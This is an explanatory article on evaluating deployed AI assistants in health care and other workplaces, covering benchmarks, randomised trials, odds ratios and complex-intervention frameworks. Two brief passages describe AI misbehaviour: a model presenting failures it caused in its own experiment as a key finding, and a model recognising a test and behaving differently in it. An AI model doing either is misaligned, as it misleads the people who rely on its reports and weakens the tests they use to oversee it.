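# Evaluating deployed AI assistants as complex interventions

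## The question and the two kinds of evaluation

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers, drafts, advises or acts for a person at work. People can evaluate an assistant by testing what it produces, usually before anybody depends on it, or by studying what changes in a workplace after staff start using it. These two broad approaches sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same product. Some of the clearest examples come from health care, partly because hospitals have adopted assistants quickly and partly because health researchers already had methods for studying new interventions in working organisations.

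An ambient scribe is an AI assistant that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose that one works perfectly, with no inventions or omissions in its drafts, and that the doctor reads each draft before signing it. The notes will probably be fuller than the ones the doctor used to type, because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complicated a decision was, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky observe in *Policy brief* (2025). Many insurers in the United States pay clinics by the visit and pay more for complex visits, and clinics use the note to show that a visit was complex. Fuller notes therefore support higher bills for the same patients and the same care.

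A grader could check every note against the recording and find no errors, and costs would still rise, because the payment rule ties payment to what the notes record. *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a January 2026 workshop where health systems, insurers and developers discussed this, describes more intensive coding as inflationary "even if accurate". Dai and colleagues think the effect could be smaller in the English NHS, where payments may vary less with what doctors record. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that insurers blame the AI billing tools, while the companies that make the tools blame the billing system. Both can be right, since the increase requires both the tool and the payment rule.

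An intervention is anything introduced to change outcomes, such as a drug, a training course or a software tool. An outcome is a result that matters in its own right, such as patients' health, staff retention or the cost of care. Notes and saved minutes are only outputs. Shand and Morris (2026) emphasise this distinction in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, their account of an evaluation of scribes in the NHS. They point out that a clinician who saves two minutes per consultation may feel less exhausted, but the saved time does not automatically lead to extra appointments. *AI as an intervention* makes the same argument about AI tools generally, starting from the patient outcome and working backwards to what developers should build and test.

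An unintended effect is an outcome, good or bad, that the people who introduced the intervention did not aim for. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes higher spending as a possible unintended consequence of detailed notes. Whether it is unintended depends on who bought the scribe and why. A medical director who wanted doctors to stop typing in the evenings did not aim for higher bills, but a finance department might have. Dai and colleagues quote one vendor's announcement that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

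The standard tool for testing is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, typically something like a bank of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Evaluators run it on a model under the same conditions each time. They also grade free text. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) sets out a scheme that combines closed-question benchmarks, a second AI system that marks written answers against a rubric, and review by human experts. Evaluators may test the model alone or the whole product. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the model often sits inside a larger system, with software that lets it carry out tasks and determines which data it receives.

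AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what its designers and users actually want. Tests can establish only part of that, so "aligned-seeming" is a more careful term for an assistant whose behaviour in tests looks helpful, honest and harmless. The term does not describe the assistant's effects in use. The imagined scribe, for example, is aligned-seeming in every respect but still makes care more expensive.

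### Three questions about one assistant

Evaluators can ask whether the model answers well, whether people use it well, and whether the organisation is better off. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. These questions loosely follow the approach that Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, where evaluators look at a system's capability, then at people's interaction with it, then at its impact on the larger systems around it. Their systemic layer is wider than one organisation and includes the economy and the natural environment, but it also covers local effects, such as those on the care a single clinic provides.

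The gap between answering well and being useful to people can be very large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of the models or to join a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better.

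The knowledge was lost at two points. First, it was lost in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and across the experiment the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Second, people left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The participants were working from written scenarios rather than their own illnesses, and all three models are now old. A newer model might do more to draw out the missing symptoms, since how well people use a model depends partly on the model. Still, a gap of about sixty percentage points is hard to explain by details of the set-up.

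"Better off" needs the most care, because it depends on whose interests one considers. With the scribe, the clinic gains revenue, the insurer pays more, and patients who owe a share of each bill pay slightly more. Doctors may go home earlier. An evaluator has to say which outcomes count, and for whom, before using any measurement to decide whether the scribe leaves people better off.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed safety evaluations of generative AI up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few examined interaction or systemic impact. Many more studies have since been done in real clinics, on AI scribes, but they use a narrow set of measures. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined an illustrative sample of six peer-reviewed evaluations. Five systematically measured both efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction, but none used a validated instrument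 to measure how well doctors and patients communicated.

### How to read a trial result

Whether people or organisations do better with an assistant is a causal question. Answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing users with non-users is a risky substitute. At the University of California San Francisco, physicians decided for themselves when to use an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) reports that adopters billed 1.81 more units of work a week relative to non-adopters. The study compared changes over time, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups. This does not account for doctors who may have signed up just as they were planning to see more patients, and the paper lists self-selection among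 its limitations.

A randomised trial assigns participants at random to receive the assistant or not. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in age, illness, enthusiasm for new software, and things nobody thought to measure. If the trial is run properly and the groups' outcomes later differ, the cause is either the assistant or chance, and statistical tests can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

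Here is an invented example. A clinic tosses a coin for each of 400 patients, and by chance the split is exactly even: 200 see a doctor who has an assistant and 200 see a doctor who does not. Within two weeks, 20 patients in the assisted group and 30 in the other group come back with the same complaint. The risks are 10% and 15%. Odds are slightly different from risks, because they divide the patients who came back by the patients who did not:

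- With the assistant: 20 / 180 = 0.111
- Without it: 30 / 170 = 0.176
- Odds ratio: 0.111 / 0.176 = 0.63

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Below 1, the event was less common with the assistant; above 1, it was more common. Since coming back is a bad result here, 0.63 favours the assistant. (Always check which group is on top. Bean and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.76 for naming a relevant condition, and it is the control group that had the higher odds.)

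The 95% confidence interval expresses how far luck could have moved the figure. For a simple trial like this one, with a, b, c and d standing for the four counts (20, 180, 30 and 170), the usual approximation is:

exp( ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

That gives an interval from 0.34 to 1.15. Strictly, if the clinic repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true odds ratio. More loosely, the interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, here from a cut of about two thirds in the odds to an increase of 15%. Because the interval includes 1, the trial has not shown that the assistant helps. It has not shown that the assistant does nothing either, though that is a common misreading. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 0.52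 and 0.76, and the clinic could be fairly confident of a benefit. For differences rather than ratios, the no-effect value is 0. The interval around the 1.81 extra billing units in San Francisco runs from 0.86 to 2.75, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though self-selection might.

Odds ratios exaggerate the relative difference in success rates when success is common. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which 77.5% of those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 32.4% of those without. The success rate was about 2.4 times as high with the model, but the adjusted odds ratio was 7.0 (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 14.4).

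Adjustment also matters because it can change which group appears to do better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without an assistant. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group, which looks slightly bad for the assistant, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 looks slightly good. Both figures are correct. They differ because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread over the 16 clinics. One clinic had 329 patients from the assisted group and 24 from the control group in the analysis, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted figure takes account of the clinic and the clinician, so it comes closer to comparing like with like. Its interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit,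 though it did not rule out a modest one.

### Beyond the pill

Modern trial methods owe much to drug research, and they suit drugs because a pill contains the same compound in every hospital and a dummy pill can look just like it. Health systems also need to know whether a stroke unit, a course in hand-washing or a new way of paying family doctors works, but staff adapt such programmes and managers drop the inconvenient parts. A programme that worked in one town can fail in the next for reasons that an average result does not explain. Health-services researchers developed methods to deal with these problems, some built around trials and some separate from them. In 2000, the UK Medical Research Council published its first framework for evaluating complex interventions, those whose effects depend on interacting parts, behaviour or setting. Researchers in another tradition, realist evaluation,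 ask what works for whom and in what circumstances. *Realist process evaluation of a co-designed intervention*, a study of support for people with dementia and their family carers, follows this tradition in counting both anticipated and unanticipated consequences as outcomes. These methods seem to suit AI tools too. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, AI tools differ from drugs in that they may change continuously, interact with complex workflows and have effects that depend heavily on context.

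There are two views on how much this should change the evaluation of assistants. On the laboratory view, good tests of output are enough. If the answers are accurate, safe and useful, good effects will mostly follow, and where they don't, the remedy is to fix the payment rule or the staff training. On the field view, evaluators have to study an assistant where people use it, because its effects depend partly on that setting.

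Few people who evaluate these systems professionally hold a pure laboratory view. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, all but two of them at Google, build their framework on grading outputs, yet they call static benchmarks "insufficient for validating real-world performance" and want monitoring after release. In the long term, they hope to follow that monitoring through to health outcomes. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), about a chain of clinics in Kenya, OpenAI wrote that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor" and attributed the difficulty to how people put models to use.

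The current disagreement is over how much to rely on laboratory tests, given the drawbacks of field trials. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark cheaply on every new version of a model, and can catch a dangerous answer before any patient receives it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* argues against relying on trials on practical grounds, because a trial typically takes a year or more and the model may be out of date by the end. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026. Shand and Morris also warn against assuming that evidence from one scribe or one setting applies to others. Their warning applies as much to a hospital relying on somebody else's trial as to one relying on a benchmark score.

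How well a test of an assistant's output predicts the outcome depends on how many people and rules come between the two. If the assistant's answer takes effect more or less directly, the test should predict most of what matters. But an AI scribe's draft affects the cost of care through a doctor, a coding rule, an insurer and a contract, and a change in any of them can change the result.

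## What a benchmark score says about an assistant in use

Suppose a clinic manager reads that a model answers 95% of medical exam questions correctly, and wants to know how many patients an assistant built on it would help. The score can't settle that on its own. The argument has three premises:

1. A benchmark holds the user, the task and the setting fixed, and nobody has to do anything with the answers.
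2. At work, an assistant's effect also depends on how often people need help, whether they act on the advice they get, and whether acting on it changes anything that matters.
3. Those three things differ between workplaces.

Two clinics can therefore install the same assistant, with the same score, and see different effects. Scores could still predict effects quite well if clinics differed only a little and models differed a lot. In that case, the model with the best score would be the best choice nearly everywhere. So most of the disagreement is about how much workplaces vary compared with how much models do.

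### A worked example

In a hypothetical clinic, clinicians see 100 patients and would make an error on 20 of those visits if they worked alone. An assistant gives advice on every visit. The advice is right 95% of the time, clinicians act on it 40% of the time, and acting on it matters to the patient in half of those cases.

- Patients helped: 20 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 3.8
- Patients harmed: 80 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.8
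- Net benefit: 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0

The harm comes from the 80 visits that were going well, where wrong advice can lead a clinician away from a good decision. On the other 20 visits the calculation treats wrong advice as neutral, since the clinician was making a mistake anyway. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change from the starting case | Helped | Harmed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
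| None | 3.80 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Advice is right 99% of the time | 3.96 | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| Advice is always right | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.0 |
| Clinicians act on 60% of the advice | 5.70 | 1.20 | 4.5 |
| Only 5 visits in 100 contain an error | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0 |

Going from 95% to 99% accuracy removes four fifths of the wrong advice and adds 0.8 to the net benefit. Getting clinicians to act on 60% of the advice adds 1.5, more than a perfect model could add at the old level of uptake. The assistant in the last row is the same as in the first, but the clinicians are more careful and the benefit disappears.

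All five rows come from one formula. Write a for the assistant's accuracy, e for the share of visits with an error, u for the share of advice that clinicians act on, and m for the share of those actions that matter:

net benefit per 100 visits = 100 × u × m × (a + e − 1)

The bracket is a simplified form of e × a − (1 − e) × (1 − a), which is the rate of correct advice on visits with an error minus the rate of wrong advice on visits without one. It is positive only when a is greater than 1 − e, meaning that the assistant is right more often than the clinicians alone. Below that point, persuading clinicians to follow the advice leads to more errors. A low score can therefore be more informative than a high one. If the clinicians get 80% of visits right and the assistant would be right on 75%, the manager can turn it down without running a trial, but an assistant that is right 95% of the time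 might help a lot or not at all.

The formula also assumes that clinicians act on good and bad advice equally often. If they recognised most of the bad advice and acted on only 10% of it, the harm would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and the net benefit would rise to 3.6, nearly as high as with the 99% model.

### What happened when the public used the models

In Bean and colleagues' experiment at Oxford, people using a model identified relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it matched any condition on these four doctors' combined list. Each participant completed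 up to two scenarios. The researchers collected 600 responses in each of the four groups between August and October 2024.

The task also includes choosing where to go for help, which is arguably more important than naming the condition because it affects what happens to the patient more directly. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, with no statistically significant difference from the control group, so access to a model had no detectable benefit or harm for this decision.

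The conversations also bear on the assumption about good and bad advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the suggestions. This suggests that lay people could not filter the advice much, at least in these scenarios, though clinicians might do better.

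Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. From MedQA, a popular benchmark built from medical licensing exams, they selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each of three models and ten scenarios, they compared the model's exam score with its users' score. The model scored higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing what to do. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so they did not show which scenarios people would find hard.

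The evidence for a large gap is stronger than the evidence for no correlation, because only six of the questions were about tinnitus and only ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Scores from so few questions are noisy, which can hide a correlation.

The team also had GPT-4o play the patient, with instructions to use simple language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

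If simulated and human scores had risen and fallen by the same amounts, a line fitted through the results would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing what to do, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, up to 0.51 either way, so a moderate relationship is still possible. A newer model with a better prompt might also make a more realistic patient. But a developer who relied on this simulation in 2024 would have been badly misled about how well the public would do with the assistant.

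Other users can benefit a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which one of the cases was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels. Of the students with a model, 85.3% ranked it first, compared with none of those without one. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, which people in the control group could look up on the NHS website, and note that rare conditions might give different results. The students needed more help, and they probably also knew which findings to give the model. The two trials differ in too many ways to separate these explanations, but both explanations fit the second premise.

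### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the sensible place to start because they are fast and cheap. Agweyu and colleagues screened 17,626 patients over twelve weeks to test one assistant in Kenya, whereas a developer can put several hundred questions to a new model in an afternoon. Most models and versions will never have their own trial, so without benchmark scores many buyers would have only a sales presentation to go on.

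Benchmarks are also repeatable. If a score drops after an update and the questions, settings and marking are the same, the cause is almost certainly the update or chance, and a few more runs can check for chance. In a clinic, the cause of a change is harder to identify because staff may have left or the flu season may have started between the two versions.

Benchmarks can also isolate the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of easy questions from a team at Google, used only single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model rather than the tools and software around it. To fix a fault, engineers need to know where it is. A field study could show that patients did no better without showing whether the advice was wrong, the display was confusing or the clinicians were too busy to read the advice.

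Most importantly, benchmarks can catch faults before anyone is exposed to them. Two people in the Oxford experiment sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The assistant correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. These were written scenarios, so nobody was harmed, but a real patient could have died. A developer could look for such inconsistency by sending hundreds of rewordings of the same message.

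Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in every 500 runs. With 1,500 independent runs, the developer has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A clinic with 30 patients a day would need 50 working days to reach 1,500 cases, and on average three patients would have received the dangerous answer by then.

All of this supports using benchmarks first, but not relying on them alone. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes its behaviour in use harder to predict. Cost is not a strong reason to skip tests with people. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. The researchers' and doctors' time would have cost far more, but a company that can afford to train a medical assistant can afford a similar study.

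### Will better models make the setting matter less?

One natural reply to the Oxford results is that a good enough model will help people nearly everywhere. Models are getting better at practical work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Some of the increase may be due to the better software around the newer models.

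Still, current models are less dependable than their headline scores suggest. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

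Small failure rates add up over a working day. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, independently, has only about a 30% chance of getting through 40 questions without a mistake. Neither figure from *Humanity's First Exam* is an estimate of reliability at work, though, because the team built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong and on which a failure would look absurd. The exam is also a benchmark, so a laboratory test can measure some of what ordinary scores leave out if it is designed to.

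Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried a more realistic test by giving models its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research, and roughly the information a new employee would have. The models had one attempt and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the finished write-up could easily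 have believed that finding.

In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on Epoch's work. Epoch is one employer marking its own tasks. Another employer might find a smaller difference or a different winner, which would make it hard to choose an assistant from an index alone.

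Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. They expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the required standard. Until a model reaches it, somebody has to find and fix its mistakes, which may use up much of the time saved. If Hong and colleagues are right, an assistant's practical value could jump after a fairly small improvement in its score, and the jump would come at different times in workplaces with different standards.

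If the model were perfect, a would be 1 and the formula would reduce to 100 × u × m × e. Wrong advice would no longer harm anyone, and every clinic with errors to correct would benefit as long as clinicians sometimes acted on the advice and it sometimes mattered. The clinic with careful staff would go from no net benefit to 1.0. But differences between clinics would remain, and some would grow. With the 95% model, a clinic that acts on 60% of the advice gets 1.5 more than one that acts on 40%, and with a perfect model it gets 2.0 more.

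A stronger reply is that improved models will change the other terms too. An assistant might ask about a symptom that a worried patient forgot to mention, or explain its advice well enough that a busy clinician acts on it. It might also be allowed to order tests itself. Uptake would then no longer be a problem, but nobody would be there to stop bad orders, so the consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured would matter much more. These changes could make outcomes depend less on the user, but they would have less effect on the rest of the setting. For example, even a flawless scribe would still raise bills wherever insurers pay more for detailed notes.

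### Proposals to bring context into AI evaluation

Researchers connected with Virginia State University have proposed ways to measure what benchmarks leave out. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) say organisations should decide what they need to know about an assistant in their own setting, and define it precisely enough to observe, before choosing a test.

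Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants an AI tool to help it hire controllers. The tool ranks the applicants, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about them. Context specification would go roughly as follows:

1. The evaluators gather the basic facts, including who will use the tool, whom it could affect, what the vendor says it does and which rules apply.
2. They interview recruiters, hiring managers and senior staff. Software can summarise the written policies, but informal workarounds and time pressure usually come out only in conversation.
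3. They turn people's worries into things to measure. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff?" becomes a question about productivity, and a worry about losing skills becomes one about over-reliance.
4. They write down how the tool might produce each effect. A recruiter who is short of time might look only at the applicants at the top of the list, for example, so the order could matter more than the scores.
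5. They decide which questions a test of the model's output can answer and which require observation at work, and put all this in a document called a context brief.

The fourth step seems the most useful. A test of the model could show whether its rankings are accurate or biased, but not whether recruiters ever scroll to the second page. Evaluators are unlikely to check that unless someone has written it down as a possibility. The brief is still only a plan, and Holmes and colleagues say clearly that it does not supply the final measures.

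Context specification is also the first of six stages in the process set out in *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. *CIRCLE* takes its name from the stages' initials and illustrates the process with a school that is considering a classroom chatbot.

1. In *Contextualize*, evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what concerns them, and write the context brief. In the example, people fear that teachers and students will leave too many decisions to the chatbot.
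2. In *Identify*, they turn this fear into behaviour they can observe, such as changes in how people review the chatbot's material, and plan how to collect the evidence.
3. In *Represent*, they run the tests with suitable people and scenarios.
4. In *Compare*, they analyse the evidence together, to see whether people really did defer to the chatbot and what followed.
5. In *Learn*, they explain the findings to the people who have to decide what to do.
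6. In *Extend*, they keep monitoring, in case the safeguards stop working or the school's circumstances change.

Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses, so a reader can trace a final figure back to the concern that prompted it. The methods are familiar, including benchmarks, usability studies, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and long-term observation. CIRCLE adds the order of the stages and the documents that link them. The process takes a lot of work, and Schwartz and colleagues accept that many teams could not sustain it alone.

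The third proposal partly addresses that problem. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, which would run large evaluations that many organisations could share. Its "testing sandbox" would give large panels of remote participants realistic tasks to do with commercial AI systems, and would record how they use the systems, work around them or give up. A "metrics hub" would then turn these records into regular indicators of usefulness and friction. Schwartz and Waters want to measure the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt tools, which they call "user entropy", instead of averaging it away. They present FRAME as a complement to benchmarks.

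They also compare most current AI evaluation to a clinical trial, and say the field lacks something like the monitoring of a drug after its release. The comparison is too generous, because much of the field has yet to reach the trial stage. A clinical trial measures what happens to patients, while most AI evaluations measure the assistant's answers rather than what happens to its users.

All three are still proposals. The rail operator and the school are illustrations rather than evaluated deployments, and FRAME's infrastructure is under development. It is therefore unknown whether an organisation that followed these steps would make better decisions than one that ran a short pilot and talked to its staff. FRAME's remote panels should be good at showing how differently people use the same assistant, much as the Oxford experiment did, but adding more participants at home won't reproduce workplace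 conditions such as a clinic's waiting room or a rail operator's hiring targets.

A clinic can estimate some of the missing numbers without any of this. If the invented clinic asks two experienced clinicians to review 200 past visits and they find errors in 40, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14.5% to 25.5%. With the other numbers unchanged from the starting case, the assistant's net benefit is between 1.9 and 4.1 per 100 visits. That range is more than twice as wide as the gain from replacing the 95% model with a perfect one, so the clinic would probably learn more from reviewing another few hundred visits than from comparing the scores of two good models.

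## What makes an intervention complex, and whether an AI assistant is one

*Framework for the development and evaluation of complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) uses the Lucky Iron Fish as an example of an intervention that seems simple until one considers its context, meaning any feature of the circumstances that shapes its effects. The fish is a small piece of iron that people put in the pot when they cook or boil drinking water. It reduced iron deficiency anaemia in women in some rural communities in Cambodia. An earlier trial found that the improvement in iron levels did not last, because seasonal changes in the water supply left less usable iron in the cooking water. A later trial in another region found little benefit, because most anaemia there came from inherited haemoglobin problems rather than diet.

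Their report is the full version of the current Medical Research Council framework, which replaced versions from 2000 and 2006. Moore, Evans and colleagues (2018) write in *From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* that the 2000 version located complexity in an intervention's components and treated a single drug as the simple case. In the 2021 version, complexity can also come from the context, or from how the intervention and context affect each other. An intervention is more complex if it has more interacting parts, requires more skills or changes in behaviour, involves more groups of people, or leaves more room for tailoring. AI assistants leave a lot of room for tailoring because a language model can write a different answer for every user.

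The technology's intricacy matters much less. Moore and colleagues repeat a well-known comparison between sending a rocket to the moon, which is complicated, and raising a child, which is complex. Engineers can divide the launch into steps with predictable results, but parents and children keep changing their behaviour in response to each other. An AI assistant might be a complex intervention because of the people who use it, but not because its language model contains billions of numbers.

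### Four perspectives and four phases

*A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper by the same team, describes four overlapping perspectives that researchers can take, with vaccines as the example. From an efficacy perspective, researchers ask whether the intervention can work in ideal conditions, for example whether a vaccine produces an immune response. From an effectiveness perspective, they ask whether a vaccination programme prevents disease in ordinary populations. From a theory-based perspective, they ask why the programme works better in some places than in others. Realist evaluation, which tests context-mechanism-outcome configurations, belongs here. From a systems perspective, they study how the programme and its surroundings change each other. As more people get vaccinated, for instance, the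 risk of infection changes, and so may people's willingness to have the vaccine.

Bean and colleagues' Oxford experiment used written scenarios, so it is close to the efficacy end, while the Kenyan trial is an effectiveness study. A benchmark comes before all four because nobody uses the assistant's answers.

Skivington and colleagues accept a trade-off between precise answers to narrow questions and less certain answers to broad ones, and they want researchers to choose whichever would help decision-makers most. The 36 experts they consulted at a 2018 workshop disagreed about what this should mean. Some wanted to abolish effect sizes, while others insisted that an evaluation has to establish whether the intervention works. Some also warned that researchers who don't name a main outcome in advance can pick whichever one improved most. This is a serious risk with AI assistants, since the software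 can log dozens of measures automatically. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* takes a middle course, advising evaluators to look for a feasible experiment first and to consider theory-based methods where the AI is part of a complex system or its impacts are hard to predict.

The framework also divides research into four phases: developing or identifying an intervention, testing feasibility, evaluation and implementation. Researchers can start at any phase, repeat one, go back or stop. An organisation that buys an assistant usually starts by identifying an existing product, so its evaluators have to work out afterwards how it is supposed to help. Even large programmes can lack this explanation. Skivington and colleagues cite an analysis of NHS diabetes prevention programme documents that found no logic model showing how the programme was expected to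 work.

### The six core elements, applied to one assistant

A clinic might let patients send questions through a website, where an AI assistant drafts replies for clinicians to edit and send. Skivington and colleagues list six core elements for researchers to consider at every phase of their research.

To assess context, the clinic should start with what it already has. The Nurse-Family Partnership, a support programme for mothers, improved a range of outcomes in American trials. A large British trial found no improvement in any of its four main outcomes, possibly because Britain already had well-organised health visiting. Similarly, a clinic with good template replies may gain little from an assistant.

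A programme theory is an explicit account of how an intervention should produce its effects, and under what conditions. Here, the theory is that clinicians can edit a draft faster than they can write a reply, so patients get answers sooner and fewer go to the emergency department while they wait. This depends on the drafts being good enough to check quickly. Each step could fail separately, so the clinic should measure editing time and waiting time as well as emergency visits.

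The stakeholders include patients, clinicians, the receptionists who sort the messages, and the supplier. Independent evaluators often fail to reproduce early positive results, and drug trials tend to favour the products of the companies that fund them. The clinic should therefore listen to the supplier but not let it choose which outcomes the evaluation measures.

The fourth element is to identify the key uncertainties, and a simple calculation can show whether one is worth resolving. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant would gain the clinic £20,000 over the year and a 50% chance that it would lose £10,000:

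- Buy it now: 0.5 × £20,000 − 0.5 × £10,000 = £5,000
- Study it first, and buy it only if it helps: 0.5 × £20,000 + 0.5 × £0 = £10,000

Even a perfect, instant study is worth at most £5,000 to this clinic, and a real one is worth less. A hundred similar clinics could together justify spending up to £500,000 on a study, but only if the assistant would help all of them or none. If it would help some and harm others, an average result is much less useful to each clinic.

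Refinement means improving the intervention along the way, within limits everyone agreed on beforehand. Skivington and colleagues describe an online exercise planner for people with diabetes that was so hard to use that it gave wrong advice. Its developers revised it several times after interviewing and observing users. The clinic might allow changes to the tone of the drafts during its evaluation but rule out sending any reply a clinician hasn't read.

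The last element is economic. The clinic pays for the licence, the training and the time spent checking drafts, but if fewer patients go to the emergency department, most of the saving may go to the hospital or an insurer. The clinic could then have good reason to cancel an assistant that was good value for the health system as a whole.

### Interventions as events in systems

If a hospital stops charging for parking, more people may drive, bus companies may cut services as fewer people use them, and patients without cars may find it harder to reach the hospital. Skivington and colleagues use this example to explain why they treat interventions as "events in systems". A system is a set of connected things that together produce their own pattern of behaviour over time, and an intervention disturbs that pattern.

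They describe four properties of such systems. The health examples in the table come from their paper, and the message assistant cases are invented.

| Property | Health example | Illustration for the message assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence: the whole system develops features that nobody planned | Young people in a group programme to reduce risky behaviour make friends with each other and take more risks | Each draft sensibly suggests an appointment "if you are worried", and together the drafts fill the diary, so urgent patients wait longer |
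| Feedback: one change strengthens or weakens another | After a ban on smoking in public places, people see less smoking, fewer young people start, and smoking becomes less visible still | Faster replies encourage patients to write more often, so clinicians rely more heavily on the drafts |
| Adaptation: the system changes its behaviour in response | When the law banned multi-buy discounts on alcohol, shops cut the price of single items to match | Managers see that messages take less time and remove the half hour set aside for them |
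| Self-organisation: order arises locally, without a central plan | Recovering drinkers formed Alcoholics Anonymous because individual treatment neglected social aspects of dependency | Nurses and receptionists agree among themselves to send every draft about medication to the pharmacist first |

Self-organisation can also undo an intervention. Moore and colleagues describe how hospital staff with established habits may "wash out" a new practice and return to the old one. A clinic could see excellent results in the first month and none by the twelfth, or the reverse if staff need time to work out a good routine. The programme theory should therefore help evaluators decide when to measure. If they are worried that managers will cut the time set aside for messages, they need to continue follow-up past the next staffing review.

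### Some borderline cases

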